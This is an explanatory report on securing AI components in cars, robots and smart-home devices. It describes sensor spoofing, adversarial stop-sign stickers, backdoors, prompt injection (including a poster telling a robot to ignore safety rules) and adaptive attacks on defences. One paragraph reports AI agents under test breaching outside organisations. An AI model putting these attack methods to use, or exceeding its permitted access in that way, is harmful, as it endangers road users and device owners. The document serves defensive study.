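# Security engineering for AI components in vehicles, robots and smart home devices

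## What has to be secured when AI controls a vehicle, a robot or a home device

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and moves or switches something in the physical world. Examples include cars with driver assistance, drones, warehouse robots, robot vacuum cleaners and networked door locks. Many current systems contain an AI component, meaning a trained model that does work nobody could write explicit rules for, such as recognising a road sign or turning a spoken request into arm movements. Researchers often call machines that depend on such models "embodied AI". Security engineering for these machines means keeping them within safe limits and their data private while an attacker tries to defeat both aims. It draws on computer security and the safety engineering of machinery, two fields that had little to do with each other for a long time.

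### From sensor to motor

When a car approaches a sign that lowers the speed limit to 30 km/h, its camera turns light into an array of numbers. A perception model, usually a neural network, converts the array into a description such as "limit 30, forty metres ahead". A planner combines this with a map, the surrounding traffic and the route, and selects a lower speed. Many times a second, a controller calculates how much braking will bring the car to that speed, and electronics at the motor and brakes carry out the command. The car slows, the next image differs slightly, and the cycle repeats.

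An attacker can interfere at each of these points. The scene is the easiest to attack, since putting a sticker on the sign requires no access to the car. The attacker can also feed false signals to the sensors. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for embodied AI, describes light projected at cameras, false echoes for lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), counterfeit satellite signals for GPS receivers, and sound that makes a drone's motion sensors register false movement. An attacker can mislead the planner with false map data or, if it contains a language model, with planted text. Commands then travel to the controller over an internal network. If that network does not verify senders, an attacker can send a forged speed command without going through any AI component. Someone who has taken over the motor's own low-level controller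 can override the planner and switch off the drive's limits on speed and torque.

Other attacks begin far from the machine. People who contribute training data can contaminate it, and suppliers can hide a backdoor in a chip, a software library or a pre-trained model. Someone who steals the password to the owner's cloud account can unlock the door or start the vacuum cleaner with valid commands. An attack through the update channel can affect the most devices, because one malicious file goes to every unit the maker has sold.

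Feng and colleagues sort what has to be secured into four layers: physical hardware, system software, algorithms, and cloud and data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, instead uses perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and "agentic" systems that use tools and memory. The exact divisions seem less important than the fact that problems spread across them. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that small errors grow as they go round the loop of perception, planning and action, partly because designers rarely pass the perception model's uncertainty on to the planner. The machine then doesn't slow down when it is acting on a guess. This account is plausible, but much of its support comes from separate experiments that the surveys have linked together, not from records of attacks on machines in daily use.

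### Safety, security and assurance

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever its cause, while security is resistance to people who try to make a system misbehave or leak data. A corroded brake line is only a safety problem. A vacuum cleaner that leaks pictures of the bedroom has a security problem, even if it never physically harms anyone. If someone alters a road sign and this leads to a collision, the problem is one of both safety and security.

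Engineers have traditionally separated safety, which covers random faults and accidents, from security, which covers deliberate acts. This separation is hard to maintain in a machine with learned perception. As Feng and colleagues observe, an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same phantom obstacle and the same emergency stop. The two events differ in how often they happen and whether someone chooses the moment, which matters a great deal for testing.

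Assurance is distinct from both safety and security. It is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system meets its safety or security requirements. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. Without such grounds, a buyer or regulator cannot tell a secure robot from an insecure one. In several industries the maker sets them out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which NIST defines as including explicit assumptions. These are worth reading closely, because a safety case for a car might be sound in every step and still assume that nobody tampers with road signs.

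### Attacks on models and ordinary software flaws

Three kinds of attack on trained models recur in the literature on vehicles, robots and homes. The definitions below are simplified from NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, without changing the model. For example, an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign, and the perception model classifies it as a speed limit sign.

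A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model during training or supply that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a drone might fly normally for months but descend whenever a particular symbol on a roof comes into view. The attacker must be able to influence both the scene and either the model or its training. Ordinary testing will almost certainly miss the backdoor because testers don't know which symbol triggers it.

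In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in the material a language model processes, and the model follows it as an instruction. This works because the program combines the designer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside text into a single input. For a robot with a camera, outside text includes any writing in view. Feng and colleagues give the example of a poster with an instruction to ignore safety rules, which could redirect a robot that uses a language model but would not affect a conventional one. The risk extends to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. A jailbreak is a related attack in which the user, rather than a third party, gets the model to bypass its restrictions.

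Ordinary software flaws, by contrast, sit in code that a person wrote or a setting that a person chose, such as a password shared by every unit or an update process that doesn't check the file's signature. An engineer can find the flaw, correct it, and show that the correction works. Nobody can do this for a network that mistakes a stickered stop sign for a speed limit sign, because the program runs exactly as written and the error comes from the combined effect of a very large number of numerical weights. Retraining on examples of one attack makes that attack succeed less often without proving much about the next. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where designers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions; no such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and developers adopt defences because they appear to work. When NIST announced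 an earlier edition of the taxonomy, it said that developers have no foolproof defence.

In a real product the two kinds of weakness combine. An attacker can use an ordinary flaw in an update server to deliver a model with a backdoor. Standard protections may also not cover the AI component. Secure boot, for instance, checks the signature on each piece of start-up software before the device runs it, but Feng and colleagues note that model weights typically load after start-up and so need their own check.

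### Why a low error rate does not settle security

Makers of perception models usually report how often the model is right. The following invented numbers show why that figure is a poor measure of security.

Suppose 1,000 cars each pass 200 signs a day and misread 1 sign in 100,000. The fleet makes 200,000 readings a day and gets 2 of them wrong. These errors are scattered across the road network, mostly where a misread sign does no harm. If someone alters one sign at a junction that these cars cross 500 times a day, and the alteration works half the time, it causes 250 errors a day at that junction alone.

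| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a day, whole fleet | 2 | about 252 |
| Errors at the chosen junction | 1 in 200 days | 250 a day |
| Share of all signs read correctly | 99.999% | about 99.87% |

The error rate at that junction has risen 50,000-fold, but the fleet as a whole still reads 99.87% of signs correctly. If the maker measures accuracy on a fixed set of photographs taken before the tampering, the result does not change. The attacker also chose the junction, and presumably picked one with poor visibility.

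A security test therefore has to look for the worst input an attacker could realistically produce, rather than average over normal driving. Vassilev and colleagues give this reason for studying "white-box" attacks, which assume that the attacker knows everything about the model. Few real attackers do, but the assumption shows how the system performs in the worst case.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the sign works half the time. That number is an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal, and it depends heavily on how the goal is defined. Fooling the perception model alone is easier than making a whole car drive too fast, because the planner may hold a map with speed limits or may wait for several consistent images before acting. A success rate from a model tested alone is therefore better read as a warning than as a forecast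 of crashes. A system-level test measures what the whole machine does as well as what one model outputs. Feng and colleagues ask researchers to test this way and judge an attack on perception by whether it changes planning and control.

### How these machines differ from a chatbot

Most recent work on AI security concerns language models that answer in text, and some of what makes text systems manageable is missing here.

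The most obvious difference from a chatbot is that the AI can cause physical harm that nobody can undo, such as hitting a pedestrian, whereas a user can ignore a bad answer. Language models now also run software that can delete files or send money, but most of those actions are easier to repair than a broken leg. Dangerous outputs are also harder to identify in advance. Chatbot filters look for harmful content, and "push the object to the table edge", an example from Ma and colleagues, contains none. Whether it is dangerous depends on what the object is and who is sitting below.

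Refusal is also a problem. An unsure chatbot can safely decline to answer, but doing nothing can have physical consequences for a drone in flight or a car on a motorway. Ma and colleagues describe an attack that aims only to make a robot's model output "stop", so that the arm hangs still while the rest of the system appears to be working.

Security checks must also be fast enough for the system they protect. At 100 km/h a car travels almost 28 metres in a second, so a delay that a chatbot user would hardly notice could use up the whole braking distance available. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the electricity grid, where a protective relay works on a 4-millisecond cycle but one method of detecting faked recordings needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That method may still be useful for checking an operator's spoken order,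 but it is too slow to run inside the control loop. Even encryption and authentication add delay, and the processor in a small device has little spare capacity.

Attackers can also get physical access to the hardware. Anyone can buy a robot vacuum cleaner and take it apart, whereas a hosted chatbot's model stays in a guarded data centre, where the provider can monitor incoming queries. Feng and colleagues list several attacks that physical access allows: using diagnostic connectors left active after manufacture, recovering secret keys from a chip's power consumption, and briefly disturbing the supply voltage so that a chip skips a security check. If every unit of a product carries the same key, an attacker who extracts it from one unit has the key to all of them.

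Finally, a car can stay on the road for well over a decade with its original computer, which makes security updates harder. The provider of a hosted model can update every user by changing one installation, but a car maker has to prepare the fix for several generations of hardware, test that the brakes still work, and reach vehicles that may be parked underground or belong to owners who postpone the installation. Hatami and colleagues treat the downtime that an operator can accept for security updates as a separate design constraint, to be settled before anyone selects defences.

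### What works against the attacker

Physical machines have advantages as well, and accounts of their insecurity tend to pass over them quickly.

Distance is probably the largest obstacle to a physical attack. Anyone with an internet connection can attack a public chatbot thousands of times an hour. Altering a sign or dazzling a sensor generally requires being there, in view of passers-by, and affects only the vehicles that pass. The attacker's signal must also be physically good enough. A counterfeit GPS signal must be stronger or better timed than the real one, and even then the receiver's own tracking and the other sensors limit how far it can shift the estimated position. These obstacles don't prevent attacks through a cloud account or an update server, so these remote routes deserve more concern than their modest share of the dramatic demonstrations suggests.

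Several sensors can check one another. If the camera indicates a sudden change of speed but the motion sensors register no acceleration, the machine can discard the suspect reading and fall back to a cautious mode. According to Feng and colleagues, this requires enough of the sensors to remain trustworthy. The checks are also limited by what each sensor can detect. Radar and lidar can confirm that a post stands at the roadside, but the car depends on its camera, and perhaps a map, to identify what is painted on the sign.

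A machine's physical limits, such as a vacuum cleaner's weak motor, also restrict what a hijacked model can do. An industrial robot should have an emergency stop that does not rely on the ordinary control software. A designer can also add a run-time monitor, a simpler, separately checked component that overrides the AI component when it is about to break a safety limit. Making a robot do one particular harmful thing seems considerably harder than making it do something wrong. Ma and colleagues report that standard jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots because the output, even if harmful, is not a command the robot can execute, but that gibberish can be enough to cause chaotic motion.

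### Terms for comparing the cases

Whether the advantages outweigh the drawbacks will vary by product and depends at least as much on people and institutions as on models. Feng and colleagues state that industry still focuses on accuracy and cost and treats security as an afterthought. They may well be right, but they cite only two surveys for this, from 2017 and 2022, which provide little evidence about products on sale in 2026. Better evidence has to come from studying specific machines and rules.

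For each product, it matters who tests it and whether the tester simulates attacks or only counts errors. Some products need an authority's permission before sale, called type approval for vehicle models, while others need none. It also matters who learns of a flaw when an outsider finds one. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and publishes it after a fix or a deadline, which assumes that the maker responds. One can often measure the time from the report until the machines are repaired, not just until a patch is published. Another consideration is what limits the damage while the flaw is known and the machine is still running.

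## How language models are secured

Researchers have probably tested language models against deliberate attack more heavily than any other kind of AI component, which makes them a useful standard of comparison for cars, robots and home devices. The most relevant models here are agents, which are language models with access to tools. The model writes a command, such as sending an email or switching on a light, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. Anyone who can steer the model's output can therefore use its tools.

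### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for almost thirty years. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a form, and a carelessly written website passes them to its database, which executes them. Developers prevent this by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database cannot treat the text as a command, whatever it contains.

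Language models do not separate instructions from data, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A model receives the developer's rules and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it only predicts the next one. Developers can put labels around the web page and train the model to ignore any instructions inside them. This helps, but the model learns only a tendency to respect the labels, and no part of the program enforces that behavior. The same limitation applies to a home assistant that reads calendar invitations or a robot that reads printed signs.

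David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection was. He describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what the system can then do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. This argument applies to current models, and someone may yet build one that separates instructions from data.

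A common rule of thumb for limiting the damage, from the software developer Simon Willison, is to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Meta's version allows an agent any two of these in a session without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security non-profit OWASP, called such rules helpful but incomplete because researchers have already made attacks work with only two of the properties present.

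### Training and filtering

The first defence is to show the model malicious requests during training and reward it for refusing them. Developers also train it to resist prompt injection by following an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that arrives through a tool. The difficulty is finding enough varied attacks to train on.

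OpenAI automates the attacker by training an attacking model and several defending models against one another, as described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as getting an agent to send out private data, and may alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It tries drafts on a defender, reads the responses and submits its best version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

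OpenAI used this method to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model against prompt injection. The attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and on an AI-powered vending machine. These are the company's own results, and Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness "remains far from solved".

The second defence is a classifier, usually a smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything suspicious. Developers can add one without retraining the main model. But the classifier is also a trained model, so an attacker can look for inputs that fool both. An injection can resemble an ordinary office note about a new filing policy, and a classifier strict enough to catch it will also block many real office notes.

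Checks written in ordinary code can work better than relying on the model to protect itself, when the developer knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defence set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that changed its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used application code to check each reply before it reached the user, and had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This result may not apply as well to physical machines, because their dangerous outputs are harder to recognise than a leaked password.

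### When the attacker adapts

How well these defences appear to work depends heavily on how researchers test them. A static test uses a fixed list of known attack texts. In an adaptive test, the attacker observes how the defence responds and adjusts the attack, as a determined criminal would.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose candidate texts, score how close each comes to success, and use the promising ones to produce the next batch. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

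| Defence against prompt injection | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent twice and compare its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

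Some of these defenses had looked excellent in static tests. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Human attackers were even more effective than the automated search, which succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios. Together, the human participants succeeded in all of them.

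The conditions favoured the attackers, who could use unlimited computing power and, against the classifiers, saw the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable between defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. The study shows that a low score on a static test is very weak evidence of security, but it did not measure how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use.

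Models have since become harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. To count, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew the exact action to trigger, so the organisers treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

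By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but adaptive attacks still succeeded. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used 16 attacking agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 87 of 100 scenarios when the agents had 150 attempts and in 66 when they had all 320. Three well-known open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, each withstood them in only one scenario.

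Weaker Gemini models had almost no success attacking Argon within 150 attempts, and only Argon itself, used as the attacker, succeeded regularly. A defence that works today may therefore fail against a stronger attacking model next year, even if the defence stays the same.

The experiment may understate how well the defences would work in a real product, for two reasons. The attackers' goals were harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading for a user who had asked to book a tutor, and a model might have refused a plainly malicious one. The researchers had also switched off Google's outer layers of defence. In a smaller test with those layers on, against an older Gemini model, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each.

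### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of succeeding and the attacker makes k = 100 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The best model in the public competition stopped 99.5% of attacks, which is still a weak defence if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts and 90% after about 460.

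The formula holds only if p stays constant. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which fits a constant p, although their count pools many people attacking many scenarios. The Google DeepMind figures fit less well. The agents broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, which would imply about 26 within 320 if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, but they broke 34. With so few scenarios, some of the difference could be chance, but attackers that learn from their failures would also produce such a difference. Against such attackers, the formula underestimates the chance of a successful attack. It overestimates that chance if some scenarios cannot be broken at all.

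A defender can also reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. Providers of hosted models can limit queries and close suspicious accounts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an injection, and the early failures may reveal the attack.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Training and classifiers both depend on a model detecting an attack. A third approach tries to make detection unnecessary by designing the system so that untrusted text cannot determine what the agent does. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke used this approach.

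CaMeL uses two language models with different privileges. Imagine that a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the notes, have them summarised, send the summary to the colleague.
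2. As the program runs, it passes the notes to the quarantined model, which writes the summary. This model has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, records where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call it checks a security policy, for example whether this recipient may read data from this source.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to an outside address, the privileged model never reads it, and the program has no step that would carry it out. The hidden text may still corrupt the summary, but it can't add a second email.

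The policies in the third step matter because an attacker may be able to do harm without changing the plan. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent lost most of its usefulness. Two other injections succeeded with the checks off, in a task where the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could turn whatever the file contained into tool calls. It is hard to see how any design could keep untrusted text from determining the agent's actions when the user has asked for that.

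Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a set of professional tasks with no attacker present. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that with CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half. Both papers propose competing designs, and their results depend on how CaMeL was set up, so the figures may somewhat understate its performance. Even the smaller reduction reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* is a large loss for a commercial product.

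The drawback arises largely because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any of the data. It needs to have the format of each tool's output in advance, and it can't easily revise the program when a document contains something unexpected. Stronger models seem to handle this better. A robot that chooses each step based on what its camera shows would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

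The protection can also fail when one component passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. One agent copied text from a database into a message to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. When the researchers added a separate channel for untrusted data between agents, no attack in their tests succeeded.

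*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The defended agent uses 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. Adding a cross-check between two models raised this to 6.57 times, and an attack on the pixels of the screen image still succeeded. According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored and undated article, no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL when the article was published.

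### Protecting the weights

A model's numerical weights can be stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the developer's classifiers, query limits or logs. They can also remove its refusals with some further training.

The provider of a hosted model can keep the weights file on its own servers, encrypt it in storage, restrict which employees can access it and watch for large outbound transfers. A car or robot that must work without a network connection has to store the weights on board, and even if the maker encrypts them, the device must decrypt them to use them. An attacker who owns the device can try the hardware attacks on keys that Feng and colleagues describe. Special chips that keep keys and decrypted data out of reach make these attacks slower and more expensive.

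Stolen weights also make other attacks easier. With the full model, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an input push the output toward the one they want. Kurakin and colleagues cite recent evidence that such calculations work less well on large new language models, so the attacker may benefit more from being able to practise in private. They can make any number of attempts without anyone logging the failures, and target the real machine only once the attack works. This removes the defender's best means of reducing k.

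The poor results of the three open-weight models in the Google DeepMind experiment are not evidence of this effect. The attackers queried those models over a network, as they did the others, so the difference presumably comes from training.

### System cards, bounties and threat lists

Developers of leading models usually publish a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and known weaknesses. System cards tell outsiders far more than most makers of household devices do, but the developer chooses which tests to include, and that choice can greatly affect how secure a model appears. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon gives success rates below 1% for attacks carried over from the public competition, but the swarm its own researchers used broke Argon in about a third of their scenarios.

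Outsiders take part in some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped design and sponsor the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, receive the full set of attacks, and developers receive the attacks on their own models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, the competition ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also paying for a three-week bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding prompt injection flaws in agents as customers use them.

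Threat lists give engineers a shared vocabulary. OWASP publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models, MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems, and NIST publishes a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. These lists were not written mainly for robots. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) judged that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS did not cover attacks across several kinds of input, such as images and sound, and that NIST covered them partly. The report promotes Cisco's own framework and gives it full marks in every category, but the gap it describes is relevant to any machine with a camera.

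The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks again puts prompt injection first, despite the relatively low number of recorded incidents noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In the announcement by OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that this is the first edition to weigh expert opinion against a large body of incident data. Expert opinion and the incident data match most clearly on "excessive agency", giving an AI system more power to act than it should have. Few recorded incidents could mean that attacks are rare, or that victims don't notice them. A Google study of public web pages, cited by SC Media, found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

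### Whether the field is mature

Security maturity is how reliably an organisation prevents, finds, fixes and reports security flaws. The leading developers of language models are now good at finding flaws. They pay people to attack their models, build automated tools that do so faster, and publish at least some of the unfavourable results.

Newer language models resist attacks that broke their predecessors, but the underlying weakness remains. Defenses that prevent attacks by design exist mainly in research papers. Standards of evidence also remain uneven a year after Nasr and colleagues' study. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a new training method, claims robustness only against static attacks. It reports tests with an automated adaptive attacker, which made no progress against most configurations, but sensibly does not treat this as proof of robustness.

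AI laboratories have also had trouble containing their models. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its agents, while being tested for hacking ability, had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. These were failures of the boundary around the model, which ordinary security engineering is supposed to handle.

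The effort to secure language models is still serious and unusually open compared with most product security, but much of it is available only to companies that can afford it. Kurakin and colleagues found that most researchers withhold their attack software for fear of misuse. The only reproducible public tool they could find succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own method succeeded in 6 against the same model. A small robot maker that buys in a language model would therefore struggle to repeat the developer's tests, let alone run them on the finished robot.

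## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

Outside researchers rarely get to test finished machines, and with cars this has shaped what people believe about altered road signs. For several years, researchers showed that stickers could fool sign-reading models running on their own computers, and journalists presented this as a warning about self-driving cars. A team at the University of California, Irvine later tried some of these attacks on four cars sold in the United States. Most of the attacks failed, for reasons that are still only partly clear.

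### The stop-sign stickers

Much of the worry goes back to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2018. The researchers wanted a model to read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Their program had full access to the model and searched for a change to the sign's surface that made this sum as small as possible:

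size of the change + penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce + average error

The error measures how far the model's answer is from "Speed Limit 45". The program averaged this error over many pictures of stop signs, taken from different distances and angles, and moved or rotated the change to match the sign in each one. A pattern that works across all the pictures has a good chance of working as a real camera approaches the sign. The researchers also confined the change to a few patches so that the printed stickers looked like graffiti.

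Eykholt and colleagues tested altered signs on two research classifiers they had trained themselves. These networks name the sign in a picture already cropped to show little else. One covered 17 American signs and was 91% accurate on its test set. It classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while recording on a phone, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Stickers designed for the other classifier, which was trained mostly on German signs, caused it to misclassify the sign in 87.5% of frames.

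The car in this experiment carried the phone but did not read the sign or react to it. The researchers cropped the pictures by hand. When they cropped more loosely and partly at random, the share of pictures that the first classifier labeled "Speed Limit 45" fell to about 70%.

A real car has a harder task than a classifier because it needs a detector to first find the sign in the whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites another group's finding that the stop-sign stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted their method to attack a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, but this result may not apply to other systems.

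### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test so far, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented cars of model years 2023 and 2024, covering four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the makers, the researchers do not reveal which model they left out or which result belongs to which car.

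The researchers tested hiding attacks, in which patches on a sign make the car miss it. They used the three published methods that had already worked on models other than the ones their inventors had used. One, RP2, is a version of the method behind the 2018 stickers. The other two are abbreviated SIB and FTE.

Car makers keep their models secret, so Wang and colleagues computed the patches on two public detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars, which is called a transfer attack. They used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, but only one of the cars recognizes both, which left five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three methods and two public detectors gave 30 combinations.

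The cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with three runs for each combination. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly in every run.

| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Remembers a sign it has seen |
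|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks between research models.

The successes don't closely match the earlier results. RP2 had transferred less than 20% of the time in its own paper, yet one version of it fooled C2's stop-sign reader every time. FTE had the best earlier record of the three, at 89.8%, and its inventors had also fooled an unnamed commercial car with it, but it failed in all ten combinations tested here. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the code was unpublished. Errors in rebuilding are unlikely to explain the mismatch, since the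 rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on research models.

C2 was easier to fool than the research models in one respect and harder in every other. Wang and colleagues guess that its maker tuned the stop-sign reader to avoid false alarms or used an older type of model, but they cannot check either guess without access to the software.

Three runs per combination is few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But the 28 failed combinations make up 84 runs with no successes, so chance cannot explain much of the result. More runs would have been hard to arrange because the light changes over an afternoon and strongly affects whether a patch works.

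I would trust the researchers' estimate of how widely the result applies rather less.

They estimate it at 33.2% or more of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by all five listed brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that one model can represent a brand's whole range.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues propose that many of the attacks failed because of "spatial memorization", in which a car stores a recognised sign together with its position and discards it only after passing that position. Driving software usually follows objects from one frame to the next with a tracker, which drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still acted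 on the hidden sign in every run, so they seem to use spatial memorization. C1 never acted on the hidden sign.

The design makes sense for ordinary driving. A new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so the car has to store the number until it reaches the sign. A driver also needs to know about a stop sign even if a lorry briefly blocks the camera's view.

Sign memory makes hiding a sign much harder. The patch has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after a single second of correct recognition. The same feature helps an attacker who wants to fake a sign, perhaps with a poster that the car takes for a stop sign. The poster only has to work once, and the car then keeps the false sign in memory until it has driven past.

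Researchers had generally scored both kinds of attack by averaging the success rate over all camera frames. An attack that always fails in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half would average 50%. Against a car with sign memory, the same attack would never hide a sign but would always make the car register one that isn't there.

### The adjusted success measure

To correct for this, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each, written f₁ to fₙ. They then estimate how many separate chances the car has to store the sign:

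m = d / (v × t)

Here d is the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The adjusted success rates are

Hiding: SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

Inventing: SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n)

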